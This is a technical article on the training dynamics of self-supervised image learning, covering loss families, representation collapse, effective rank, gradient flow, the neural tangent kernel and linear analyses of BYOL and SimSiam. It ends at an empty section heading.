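# Training dynamics of self-supervised learning: kernel and feature-learning analyses of representation collapse

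## Self-supervised objectives, kinds of collapse and the mathematics of training

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. In the most common form for images, a program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours, and the network is trained to give both copies similar outputs. Researchers then reuse the network for tasks such as classification, where labels may be scarce. By 2021 the approach had nearly caught up with supervised training. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) compared linear classifiers trained on frozen self-supervised features on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best reached 75.3% accuracy, against 76.5% for a network of the same design trained with labels.

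A network that ignores its input and always gives the same output treats the two copies exactly alike but has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Some training methods penalise it directly. With others, collapse would satisfy the objective perfectly, yet training does not end up there in practice. Explaining why takes some mathematics.

### Four families of loss

A view is an altered copy of an input. Two views of the same input form a positive pair, and views of two different inputs form a negative pair. During training, the network usually consists of a backbone and a small head on top of it called the projector. Researchers discard the projector after training and keep the backbone. The embedding, written $z$ for one view and $z'$ for the other, is the vector that enters the loss.

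Contrastive losses use both kinds of pair. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, the usual example. It takes $N$ inputs, makes $2N$ views, and compares embeddings by cosine similarity, $\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=u\cdot v/(\|u\|\|v\|)$. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

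This is the loss of a classifier that picks out the partner of view $i$ from the $2N-1$ other views. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much weight the most similar negatives get. Losses of this form are called InfoNCE. They need many negatives to work well. A batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 for each positive pair.

The second family does without negatives. In BYOL, the method of Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, a predictor $q$ maps the embedding of one view to a guess at the embedding that a separate target network gives the other view:

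$$\mathcal L=\left\|\frac{q(z)}{\|q(z)\|}-\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right)\right\|^2=2-2\,\mathrm{sim}(q(z),\mathrm{sg}(z')).$$

Here sg is the stop-gradient, which treats the target as a constant when gradients are computed. The target network's weights $\xi$ are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the trained weights $\theta$, updated by $\xi\leftarrow m\xi+(1-m)\theta$, with $m$ rising from 0.996 to 1. A target produced this way is called an EMA target. BYOL also computes the loss with the two views swapped and adds the two losses.

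The idea grew out of the odd result that a randomly initialised network scored 1.4% on ImageNet, but a second network trained to predict the first one's outputs scored 18.8%. Training on a poor network's outputs can produce a better network, which can then serve as the next target.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that the moving average was dispensable. Their method, SimSiam, sends both views through the same network:

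$$\mathcal L=-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}(q(z),\mathrm{sg}(z'))-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}(q(z'),\mathrm{sg}(z)).$$

Decorrelation losses act on the statistics of a whole batch. For Barlow Twins, Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, computed the correlation $C_{ij}$, across the batch, between coordinate $i$ of one view's embedding and coordinate $j$ of the other's, and pushed the resulting matrix towards the identity:

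$$\mathcal L=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2.$$

The diagonal term makes the two views agree. The off-diagonal term stops coordinates from repeating each other. VICReg separates these jobs further. For batches $Z$ and $Z'$ of $n$ embeddings in $d$ dimensions,

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\|z_i-z_i'\|^2+\mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+\nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')],$$

$$v(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{j}\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\Big),\qquad c(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(Z)_{ij}^2,$$

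where $z^j$ collects the values of coordinate $j$ over the batch. Bardes and colleagues used $\lambda=\mu=25$, $\nu=1$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$. The square root in $v$ looks like a detail but matters. The gradient of the variance itself fades to nothing as a coordinate's values bunch together, so a penalty on the variance would lose its force just when collapse was near.

The fourth family is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the embedding of one part or view of an input from that of another. In the general form that *DT-JEPA* (2026) gives,

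$$\mathcal L=\|g(f_\theta(x_C),a)-f_{\bar\theta}(x_T)\|^2,$$

where $x_C$ is the context, $x_T$ the target, $f_{\bar\theta}$ an EMA target network, $g$ the predictor and $a$ extra information about the target. In I-JEPA, the version for images in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), the context is one large block of a picture with the target regions cut out. The predictor receives the context's embeddings and tokens that mark the missing positions, and it predicts the embeddings of the patches in, typically, four target blocks. The algebra is close to BYOL's. The main differences are that I-JEPA hides parts of an image where BYOL distorts it, and that the I-JEPA predictor has information about which part it must predict.

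### Complete and dimensional collapse

Complete collapse means that every input receives the same embedding. A loss such as $\mathbb E\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2$ over pairs of views, which uses only positive pairs, is never negative and equals zero when $f(x)=c$ for every $x$. A constant output is therefore a global minimum, and an ordinary network produces one when the weights of its last layer are zero. Adding a predictor does not change this, because the predictor can learn to map $c$ to $c$. The table gives the value of each loss at a constant, non-zero embedding, with a predictor that maps $c$ to $c$ where the method has one.

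| Loss | Value at a constant embedding | Is this the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive pairs only | $0$ | Yes |
| BYOL | $0$ | Yes |
| SimSiam | $-1$ | Yes |
| JEPA | $0$ | Yes |
| SimCLR | $\log(2N-1)$, about 9.0 for $N=4096$ | No |
| Barlow Twins | $0/0$, or $d$ with a small constant in the denominator | No |
| VICReg | $2\times25\times0.99=49.5$ | No |

Stop-gradient changes the derivative that the optimiser follows but not the value of the loss at any setting of the weights, so it changes no entry in this table. Chen and He trained SimSiam with and without it, keeping everything else the same. Without it, the loss fell almost immediately to $-1$, the outputs had no spread, and ImageNet accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance. With it, the spread of the normalised outputs stayed near $1/\sqrt d$, roughly the value for vectors distributed evenly over a sphere, and accuracy reached 67.7%.

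Both runs had the same loss function and therefore the same minima, so the minima cannot explain the difference between them. An explanation has to account for how the weights change during training. For linear networks, removing stop-gradient provably leads to collapse. BYOL differs even more from ordinary minimisation, since its moving-average update is not a gradient step on the loss. Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL's updates to the trained and target weights are not joint gradient descent on any single function.

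Asymmetry alone is not enough to prevent collapse, because the position of the stop-gradient matters too. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) moved the stop-gradient to the predictor's input, so that only the target side trained the encoder, and the network collapsed. It also collapsed when they put the predictor on both sides.

Dimensional collapse is less visible because embeddings still differ from one input to the next, but they fill only a low-dimensional part of the available space. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, linked it to strong correlation between coordinates. In the extreme case where all $d$ coordinates of the embedding are equal, with variance 1, the embeddings lie on a line, yet VICReg's variance term is fully satisfied. Only the covariance term $c(Z)$,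 which equals $d-1$, penalizes this collapse.

Negative pairs do not spread embeddings over every dimension. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR with 128-dimensional embeddings and found that a number of the singular values of the embedding covariance matrix had dropped to practically zero. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) locates this collapse in the projector's output, not the backbone's.

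Counting non-zero singular values is a poor way to measure this, because noise and rounding keep nearly all of them above zero. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smooth substitute. Stack the embeddings into a matrix, take its singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$, divide each by their sum to get $p_k$, and compute

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

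For a flat spectrum $(1,1,1,1)$, every $p_k$ is $1/4$, the entropy is $\log 4$, and the effective rank is 4. For a concentrated spectrum $(97,1,1,1)$, the entropy is about $0.168$, and the effective rank is $e^{0.168}\approx1.18$. Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 4. Without mean subtraction, complete collapse to a non-zero constant gives an effective rank of 1, the minimum.

Comparing effective ranks between papers takes some care, because the formula can be applied to the singular values or to their squares, which are proportional to the eigenvalues of the uncentred covariance matrix (*PEIRA*, 2026). Using the squares would turn 1.18 into about 1.003. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), who brought the measure into self-supervised learning in *RankMe*, found that high rank was necessary for good performance but not sufficient, and advised using it only to compare runs of the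 same method.

### Gradient flow

Gradient descent moves the weights in small jumps. Theorists mostly study its limit for very small steps, gradient flow, which is a differential equation:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta).$$

The simplest self-supervised model is already enough to watch a collapse happen. Let the input be a number, and let its two views be $x=s+n$ and $x'=s+n'$, where $s$ is the shared content and $n,n'$ are independent noises with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The network is a single weight, $z=wx$. With positive pairs only,

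$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\mathbb E(z-z')^2=\tfrac12w^2\,\mathbb E(n-n')^2=\sigma^2w^2,$$

so $dw/dt=-2\sigma^2w$, and the solution is $w(t)=w(0)\,e^{-2\sigma^2t}$. The weight shrinks exponentially, and every embedding shrinks to zero with it. The shared content $s$ has dropped out of the equation altogether. Nothing in this loss rewards the network for keeping it.

With vector inputs and a weight matrix, the weights along each eigenvector of the noise covariance follow this equation independently, and each such direction is called a mode. If two modes have noise variances 1 and 0.1 and equal starting weights, then at $t=2$ the first weight has fallen to 1.8% of its starting value and the second only to 67%. The embeddings therefore nearly lose a dimension long before they collapse completely.

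Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-2\eta\sigma^2$ at each step, so the weight grows without bound when $\eta>1/\sigma^2$. This divergence does not occur in the continuous equation for gradient flow.

### The neural tangent kernel and feature learning

In a deep network the weights interact and solutions like the one above are rarely available. It can help to follow the outputs instead. Let $J(x)=\partial f(x)/\partial\theta$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's output at $x$ with respect to all its weights, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output at training input $x_i$. Where a method uses stop-gradient, $g_i$ leaves out the part that would flow through the target. Under gradient flow the weights move by $d\theta/dt=-\sum_iJ(x_i)^{\!\top}g_i$, and the chain rule then gives

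$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i\Theta(x,x_i)\,g_i,\qquad \Theta(x,x')=J(x)J(x')^{\!\top}.$$

$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced. It measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. The equation is exact for a network of any size, but $\Theta$ generally changes with the weights, so the equation can't be solved without also knowing how $\Theta$ changes.

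It becomes solvable when the network is very wide. Consider $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n a_jw_jx$, a two-layer linear network with $n$ hidden units. Its kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n(a_j^2+w_j^2)\,xx'.$$

With one hidden unit, a substantial change in the output requires a substantial change in $a_1$ or $w_1$, which also changes the kernel. With a million units, each weight has to move by only about $1/\sqrt n$, or a thousandth, to change the output by a normal amount, so the kernel, an average over the units, barely changes. Jacot and colleagues proved more generally that, as the widths of a fully connected nonlinear network grow, the NTK tends to a fixed kernel at initialisation and stays there throughout training. For least-squares regression, the error along each eigenfunction of this kernel then decays as $e^{-\lambda_kt}$, where $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue, so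 the network learns the directions with large eigenvalues first.

Training in which the NTK barely changes is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. The network then behaves as a linear model on features fixed by its random initialisation. The theorem requires the size of the loss gradient with respect to the network's outputs, integrated over training time, to stay bounded as the width grows. Least-squares regression meets this condition because the error relative to a fixed target only shrinks. Self-supervised losses have no fixed target, so whether the NTK stays nearly constant under them needs separate proof.

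In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden features change to fit the structure of the data. A hidden unit that began as a random mixture of pixels may come to respond to an edge or a texture. Jacot and colleagues noted that in their limit the change in each hidden activation shrinks towards zero, but the many small changes together still affect the output.

Researchers disagree about how well the kernel regime describes networks used in practice. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, point out that predictors built from the kernels of infinitely wide networks sometimes match or outperform the networks themselves. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, call kernel approximations inaccurate for finite-width and transformer networks. They add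 that most theory, whether kernel or feature-learning, concerns supervised losses. The distinction between the two matters more in self-supervised learning because the goal of training is to produce features. A theory that holds features fixed can describe only how training selects and combines those already present in the randomly initialized network.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

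An exact solution, like the exponential above, gives the full path of the weights and the precise condition under which they vanish, but it requires a model simple enough to solve, which nearly always means a linear one. Limit theorems cover nonlinear networks and fairly general data, but they describe behavior as the width goes to infinity, so without a bound on the error they guarantee nothing about a layer of 2,048 units.

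Proofs on constructed data, by contrast, study nonlinear networks whose features change during training. To make the analysis tractable, the theorist builds data from a known signal and known noise, then proves that training learns one or the other. Such a proof shows that a mechanism can operate, but whether photographs resemble the constructed data closely enough for it to operate on them is an empirical question.

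Measurements on deep networks avoid this gap but mostly yield correlations. For example, effective rank tends to rise with accuracy among runs of the same method, but this alone does not show that raising the rank would raise the accuracy.

Interventions give better evidence about causes, because the experimenter changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. The SimSiam runs with and without stop-gradient are a clean example, but they did not settle how stop-gradient prevents collapse. Chen and He suggested that SimSiam in effect alternates between two optimisation problems, and that the predictor approximates an average over many views. Zhang and colleagues tested the predictor's proposed role by replacing it with an average computed directly, from 10 and then 25 views per image, and the network collapsed both times.

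## Linear networks without negative pairs

SimSiam's embeddings stay spread out with stop-gradient and collapse without it, although both runs use the same loss function. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) explains the difference using a model in which the encoder, the predictor and the target network are each a single matrix. The resulting equations are simple enough to analyse largely by hand.

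### The coupled equations

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two views of an input $x$, drawn independently from the same distribution of alterations. With the matrices $W$ for the encoder, $W_p$ for the predictor and $W_a$ for the target network, the loss is a plain squared error:

$$J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|W_pWx_1-\mathrm{sg}(W_ax_2)\|^2.$$

The data enter only through two matrices, $X$ and $X'$. Let $\bar x$ be the average of all views of $x$. For data with mean zero, $X=\mathbb E[\bar x\bar x^\top]$ is the covariance of the averaged views, and $X'$ is the covariance that augmentation adds around that average. The two views are independent given $x$, so augmentation noise averages out of $\mathbb E[x_2x_1^\top]=X$ but remains in $\mathbb E[x_1x_1^\top]=X+X'$.

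Differentiating $J$ with the target held constant gives

$$\dot W_p=\alpha_pRW^\top-\eta W_p,\qquad \dot W=W_p^\top R-\eta W,\qquad \dot W_a=\beta(W-W_a),$$

$$R=W_aX-W_pW(X+X').$$

A dot denotes a time derivative. $\alpha_p$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, and $\beta$ sets how fast the EMA target follows the encoder. From here on, $\eta$ denotes the weight decay, not the step size. Weight decay steadily pulls every weight towards zero. SimSiam is the case $W_a=W$ with the stop-gradient kept.

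### The balance relation

The same matrix $R$ drives both the encoder and the predictor, and this ties their weights together. Multiply the predictor's equation on the left by $W_p^\top/\alpha_p$ and the encoder's on the right by $W^\top$. Both now contain $W_p^\top RW^\top$, so

$$\tfrac{1}{\alpha_p}W_p^\top(\dot W_p+\eta W_p)=(\dot W+\eta W)W^\top.$$

Adding this equation to its own transpose turns the products into derivatives of $W_p^\top W_p$ and $WW^\top$. For the difference $D=WW^\top-\alpha_p^{-1}W_p^\top W_p$ the result is

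$$\dot D=-2\eta D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D(t)=e^{-2\eta t}D(0).$$

This holds for any data and any behaviour of the target network. With weight decay, the gap between encoder and predictor closes exponentially. The predictor therefore cannot end up doing all the matching while the encoder, the part researchers keep, learns nothing. Without weight decay, the initial gap never closes.

### Why stop-gradient and the predictor are both needed

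Suppose now that the gradient also flows through the target, with $W_a=W$. Two more terms appear in the encoder's equation, and after collecting them it reads

$$\dot W=-(W_p^\top W_p+I)WX'-(W_p-I)^\top(W_p-I)WX-\eta W.$$

Every term pulls $W$ towards zero. To see this, stack the columns of $W$ into one long vector $w$. The equation becomes $\dot w=-H(t)w$ with

$$H=X'\otimes(W_p^\top W_p+I)+X\otimes(W_p-I)^\top(W_p-I)+\eta I,$$

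where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which packs multiplication from the left and the right into a single matrix. $H$ has no negative eigenvalues. Tian and colleagues assume a little more, namely that its smallest eigenvalue stays above some $\lambda_0>0$ throughout training. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\tfrac12\|w\|^2=-w^\top Hw\le-\lambda_0\|w\|^2,$$

so $\|W(t)\|\le e^{-\lambda_0t}\|W(0)\|$ and the encoder collapses to zero.

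The condition is mild because either positive weight decay, which adds $\eta I$ to $H$, or augmentation noise in every direction is enough to guarantee it. It can fail when there is no weight decay and the augmentations leave some input direction unchanged. An identity predictor then predicts that direction perfectly, and nothing shrinks it.

The encoder still collapses if the stop-gradient is kept but the predictor is removed. With $W_p=I$ and $W_a=W$, the matrix $R$ reduces to $-WX'$ and the encoder follows $\dot W=-W(X'+\eta I)$. In the previous section's one-weight model, the weight shrank at rate $2\sigma^2$ under the full gradient. Stop-gradient alone only halves this rate to $\sigma^2$.

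The underlying effect is regression to the mean, since the best linear prediction of one noisy view from another is a shrunken copy. If the shared content has variance 1 and augmentation adds variance $\sigma^2$, the best factor is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. Without a predictor, the encoder has to shrink to apply this factor. But the target is a copy of the encoder, so it shrinks too, and the encoder has to shrink again. A predictor can apply the factor instead, so the encoder doesn't have to shrink. Without weight decay, training can stop wherever $W_a=W$ and $W_pW=WX(X+X')^{-1}$. If $W_p=I$, this condition allows $W$ to be nonzero only along directions with no augmentation noise. The predictor doesn't increase what this network can express, as Tian and colleagues point out, but it allows training to stop somewhere other than zero.

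### From matrices to modes

These equations are still hard to solve in general, so Tian and colleagues made three simplifying assumptions:

- **Proportional EMA.** The target is always a multiple of the encoder, $W_a=\tau(t)W$. This $\tau$ is the target ratio, unrelated to the temperature in SimCLR's loss.
- **Isotropic data.** The averaged views have covariance $X=I$, and augmentation adds equal noise in every direction, $X'=\sigma^2I$.
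- **Symmetric predictor.** $W_p$ starts symmetric, and a symmetrised version of its equation keeps it so.

The first assumption held fairly well in the paper's simulations, where the normalised correlation between $W_a$ and $W$ stayed near 0.9 even with a slow EMA and heavy weight decay. The third, that the predictor is symmetric, also has some support, since with weight decay and fixed embedding statistics the predictor's only equilibrium is symmetric. But forcing symmetry on deep networks trained without EMA badly damaged their features. Isotropy is the most restrictive assumption, since it makes all input directions alike.

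Let $F=WXW^\top$ be the correlation matrix of the embeddings of averaged views. (For single views the matrix is $(1+\sigma^2)F$, which has the same eigenvectors.) The assumptions then give

$$\dot W_p=\alpha_p\Big[\tau F-\tfrac{1+\sigma^2}{2}\,(W_pF+FW_p)\Big]-\eta W_p,$$

$$\dot F=\tau\,(W_pF+FW_p)-(1+\sigma^2)(W_p^2F+FW_p^2)-2\eta F.$$

Two symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors exactly when they commute, so the commutator $L=FW_p-W_pF$ measures how far the predictor is from alignment with the embeddings. Substituting the two equations into $\dot L$ gives

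$$\dot L=-(KL+LK),\qquad K=(1+\sigma^2)\Big[\tfrac{\alpha_p}{2}F+W_p^2\Big]-\tau W_p+\tfrac32\eta I.$$

If the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ stays above some $\lambda_0>0$, then $\|L(t)\|\le e^{-2\lambda_0t}\|L(0)\|$, and the eigenvectors of the predictor align with those of the embedding correlation matrix. This condition must hold throughout training, so checking the starting weights is not enough. The term $-\tau W_p$ can make it fail while the weights are small. But Tian and colleagues observed gradual alignment in a ResNet-18, a standard image network that none of the three assumptions describes exactly.

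Once the eigenvectors agree, they stop moving and each one evolves separately. Let $p$ be the predictor's eigenvalue along one eigenvector and $s$ the eigenvalue of $F$, which measures the encoder's strength there. Each mode then follows

$$\dot p=\alpha_ps\,[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p]-\eta p,$$

$$\dot s=2ps\,[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p]-2\eta s,$$

$$\dot\tau=\beta(1-\tau)-\tau\,\frac{\dot s}{2s}.$$

The last equation is hard to reconcile with the first assumption, because a single $\tau$ for the whole network would require every mode to grow at the same relative rate. In effect, each mode needs its own target ratio.

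### When a mode dies

For a single mode the balance relation becomes $s=p^2/\alpha_p+ce^{-2\eta t}$, where $c=s(0)-p(0)^2/\alpha_p$. Suppose the weights start balanced, so that $c=0$, and take $\tau=1$ and $\alpha_p=1$. Then $s=p^2$ throughout, and one equation remains:

$$\dot p=p^2\big(1-(1+\sigma^2)p\big)-\eta p.$$

Growth is proportional to $p^2$ for small $p$, because the encoder and the predictor amplify each other and both start weak. Decay is proportional to $p$. A small enough mode therefore always loses. The non-zero fixed points are

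$$p_\pm=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4\eta(1+\sigma^2)}}{2(1+\sigma^2)}.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the two nonzero fixed points are at about 0.12 and 0.54. At $p=0.10$ the derivative is $0.0085-0.0100=-0.0015$, so the mode shrinks. At $p=0.15$ it is $0.0174-0.0150=+0.0024$, so the mode grows toward 0.54. The lower fixed point is unstable, while zero and 0.54 are both stable. A mode collapses to zero if its predictor eigenvalue starts below the lower fixed point, even if it starts negative.

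| Weight decay $\eta$ | Starting value a mode must exceed | Final value if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| above 1/6 | none is high enough | – |

The two fixed points meet at $\eta=1/6$, and above that value every mode decays to zero. For smaller $\eta$, modes that start below the threshold decay to zero and the rest survive. The collapse is dimensional if only some modes start below the threshold and complete if all do.

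### Weight decay, predictor speed and EMA

The table makes weight decay look purely harmful. Without it, any positive balanced mode grows. But real weights seldom start balanced, and then weight decay has a use. With $\eta=0$ and $\tau=1$, a surviving mode's predictor still settles at $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, the right shrinkage factor. The encoder's final strength, however, is

$$s(\infty)=s(0)+\frac{p(\infty)^2-p(0)^2}{\alpha_p},$$

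which still depends on the random starting weights. Weight decay erases that memory. The encoder's strength then also reflects how noisy the augmentation is.

Weight decay also helps alignment. For a balanced mode, the corresponding eigenvalue of $K$ is $\tfrac32(1+\sigma^2)p^2-\tau p+\tfrac32\eta$. With $\sigma^2=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, this is positive for every $p$ once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.074. At $\eta=0.1$, the value in the worked example, misalignment therefore does not grow, and modes can still survive. At $\eta=0.01$, the eigenvalue is negative for $p$ between about 0.016 and 0.43. A mode that starts small has to grow through that range, where misalignment can increase.

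An EMA target can also keep modes aligned. While the encoder grows quickly, the target lags behind and $\tau$ is small. At $\tau=0.3$ and $\eta=0.01$, the eigenvalue of $K$ is positive for every $p$, and the mode moves towards a fixed point near 0.16. As growth slows, the target catches up, $\tau$ rises towards 1, and the fixed point moves up to 0.66. At a non-zero fixed point, the eigenvalue of $K$ is $\tau p/2$, which is positive, so a mode that stays close to its moving fixed point stays aligned. Tian and colleagues describe this as an automatic curriculum. It slows training and raises the threshold that a mode must exceed early on to avoid collapse. The threshold is 0.042 at $\tau=0.3$, compared with 0.010 at $\tau=1$.

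A faster predictor helps prevent collapse in modes that start out of balance. Without weight decay, $s-p^2/\alpha_p$ is constant, so a mode with $s(0)>p(0)^2/\alpha_p$ can never reach $s=0$. For example, take $p(0)=0.3$ and $s(0)=0.05$. At $\alpha_p=1$ the threshold $p(0)^2/\alpha_p$ is 0.09, so this condition doesn't rule out collapse. At $\alpha_p=4$ the threshold is 0.0225, and the mode cannot collapse.

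However, a faster predictor reduces how much the encoder learns, because the encoder's gain in the formula for $s(\infty)$ is divided by $\alpha_p$. At $\alpha_p=100$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, the predictor adapts, but the same mode gains less than 0.004 in encoder strength over the whole of training. Tian and colleagues connect this with Chen and He's finding that updating SimSiam's predictor too often lowers accuracy. With weight decay, the conclusion depends on whether the predictor's decay scales with its learning rate. In these equations it does not. If it does, as in common optimisers, the resting point becomes $s=p^2$ for any $\alpha_p$, and a faster predictor no longer reduces the encoder's final strength.

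### Which directions survive

With isotropic data, we can show that a network avoids collapse but not what it learns, because all directions are equivalent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision*, split the input space into a nuisance subspace, where augmentation adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a subspace that augmentation leaves unchanged. They set the predictor to $(WW^\top)^\alpha$ at every moment instead of training it, and initialized the encoder as $W=\delta I$.

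For $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the exponent in Tian and colleagues' DirectPred method, the encoder's strength in each direction obeys exactly the equation of the worked example, with $p$ now standing for that strength. The difference is that each direction has its own noise variance $v$. The condition for having a non-zero resting point, $\eta<1/(4(1+v))$, becomes a cut-off on noise:

$$v<\frac{1}{4\eta}-1.$$

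At $\eta=0.1$, the cut-off for augmentation noise is 1.5. A direction with more noise decays to zero from any starting point, while a noiseless direction that starts above 0.11 grows to 0.89. If the nuisance noise exceeds the cut-off and $\delta$ is large enough, weight decay removes the nuisance features, and $W$ converges to a multiple of the projection onto the subspace that augmentation leaves unchanged.

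Losing dimensions in this way can be useful. Wang and colleagues proved that if the labels of a later regression task depend only on a subspace of dimension $r$ that the augmentations leave unchanged, a good estimate of the projection onto it reduces the number of labelled examples needed from order $d$, the full input dimension, to order $r$. For $\alpha=1$, a number of unlabelled examples polynomial in $d$ is enough to learn that projection. The benefit depends on the augmentations changing only features the task doesn't need. If they alter colour and the task is to tell ripe fruit from unripe, the projection removes the colour information the task depends on.

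### Dropping the extra assumptions

Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, returned to the linear model without isotropy, a proportional target or a symmetric predictor. They also allowed the two views to come from different distributions. For training on the original objective, with the gradient flowing through both branches, they found a shorter proof of collapse:

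$$\frac{d}{dt}\tfrac12\|W\|^2=-\mathbb E\|W_pWx_1-Wx_2\|^2-\eta\|W\|^2\le-\eta\|W\|^2.$$

The encoder always goes to zero. Halving $W$ halves both the prediction and the target, so for any fixed predictor, shrinking the encoder reduces the error. Ponce and colleagues say the result does not need the earlier eigenvalue condition, but their proof requires $\eta>0$, which guarantees that condition. The result is more general because it places fewer restrictions on the two views.

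They also proved the conjecture of Grill and colleagues that BYOL's updates are not gradient descent on any single function. Their result covers both stop-gradient and EMA training, and it extends to smooth nonlinear networks that end in a linear layer. The idea is easy to check with one encoder weight $w$ and one predictor weight $p$. Leaving out weight decay and setting $W_a=W$, stop-gradient training follows

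$$\dot w=p\,[Xw-(X+X')pw],\qquad \dot p=w\,[Xw-(X+X')pw].$$

If $\dot w$ and $\dot p$ were the partial derivatives of one smooth function, then $\partial\dot w/\partial p$ would equal $\partial\dot p/\partial w$. The first is $Xw-2(X+X')pw$ and the second is $2Xw-2(X+X')pw$. They differ by $Xw$, which is zero only if the encoder $w$ or the shared content $X$ is zero. In the general case, Ponce and colleagues showed that the mismatch can vanish for particular data distributions, but that an arbitrarily small change to the data restores it.

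The flow does not minimise any function, so its analysis centres on finding equilibria and determining whether they are stable. Ponce and colleagues considered full-rank encoders whose embeddings have more dimensions than the input. At an equilibrium, $W^\top W$ solves a system of quadratic equations, which in general has finitely many solutions. Each solution gives a family of encoders that differ only by a rotation of the embedding space. For small enough weight decay, at least one such family exists after an arbitrarily small change to the data.

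They then argued that these equilibria are in general asymptotically stable, meaning that training that starts near one returns to the family of equilibria, though not to the same point because of the rotations. The proposition does not show that training reaches a useful equilibrium from an ordinary starting point, and according to its proof, the collapsed point is also stable.

For a one-dimensional input, they found the same structure as in the worked example. The non-zero equilibria lie on two spheres, and with the same $\sigma^2$ and $\eta$ the radii are again 0.12 and 0.54. The inner sphere consists of saddle points and the outer one is stable. In 10,000 simulated runs with random parameters, EMA training reached the outer sphere 92.8% of the time and stop-gradient training 82.0%. All the other runs ended at zero, so neither procedure rules out collapse even here, though the percentages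 depend on how the runs were initialised.

Ponce and colleagues regard the unstable inner sphere as specific to one-dimensional inputs, which seems too strong. With two input directions that do not interact and have different noise variances, one mode can sit at its lower fixed point and the other at its upper one. The encoder then has full rank and is at equilibrium, but a small perturbation drives the first mode away from its fixed point. Changing the data slightly shifts the fixed points without removing the instability. *PEIRA*, a follow-up by three of the same authors, reached a narrower conclusion for a related model in which the predictor is always optimal. In that model, a mode at its lower fixed point makes an equilibrium unstable, and complete collapse is stable.

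The weights of a deep network may never converge during training. Ponce and colleagues trained V-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive network for video, for 300,000 steps, once with stop-gradient alone and once with EMA. The size of the weight updates did not tend to zero in either run. Accuracy on action recognition rose at first in both runs, then fell late in training with stop-gradient alone and levelled off with EMA. An analysis of equilibria therefore describes only part of how such a network trains, since its features may be most useful while the weights are still changing.

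### What a linear encoder leaves out

A linear encoder without a bias term cannot give every input the same non-zero embedding, because if $Wx$ is constant for all $x$, it is zero. The model therefore lacks the most familiar form of complete collapse and can collapse completely only if its weights shrink to zero. BYOL and SimSiam use cosine losses, which ignore the length of an embedding, so shrinking weights do not by themselves amount to collapse in those methods.

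The equations depend on the data only through the covariances $X$ and $X'$. Two data sets with the same covariances therefore train the network identically, even if one has ten distinct clusters and the other is Gaussian. A linear encoder can strengthen, weaken or mix its input coordinates, but it cannot build an edge or object detector from pixels. Adding more linear layers changes how fast the network learns but does not remove this limit.

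The balance relation applies more widely than the other results. It also holds when the encoder computes $Wh(x)$, where $h$ is any nonlinear network, and passes the result directly to a linear predictor $W_p$. The gradients of $W$ and $W_p$ still share a common factor, so the same derivation works however $h$ changes during training. The relation no longer holds in this form for BYOL's standard predictor, which has two layers with a nonlinearity between them.

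## Optimal predictors, cosine losses and conflicting data in small solvable models

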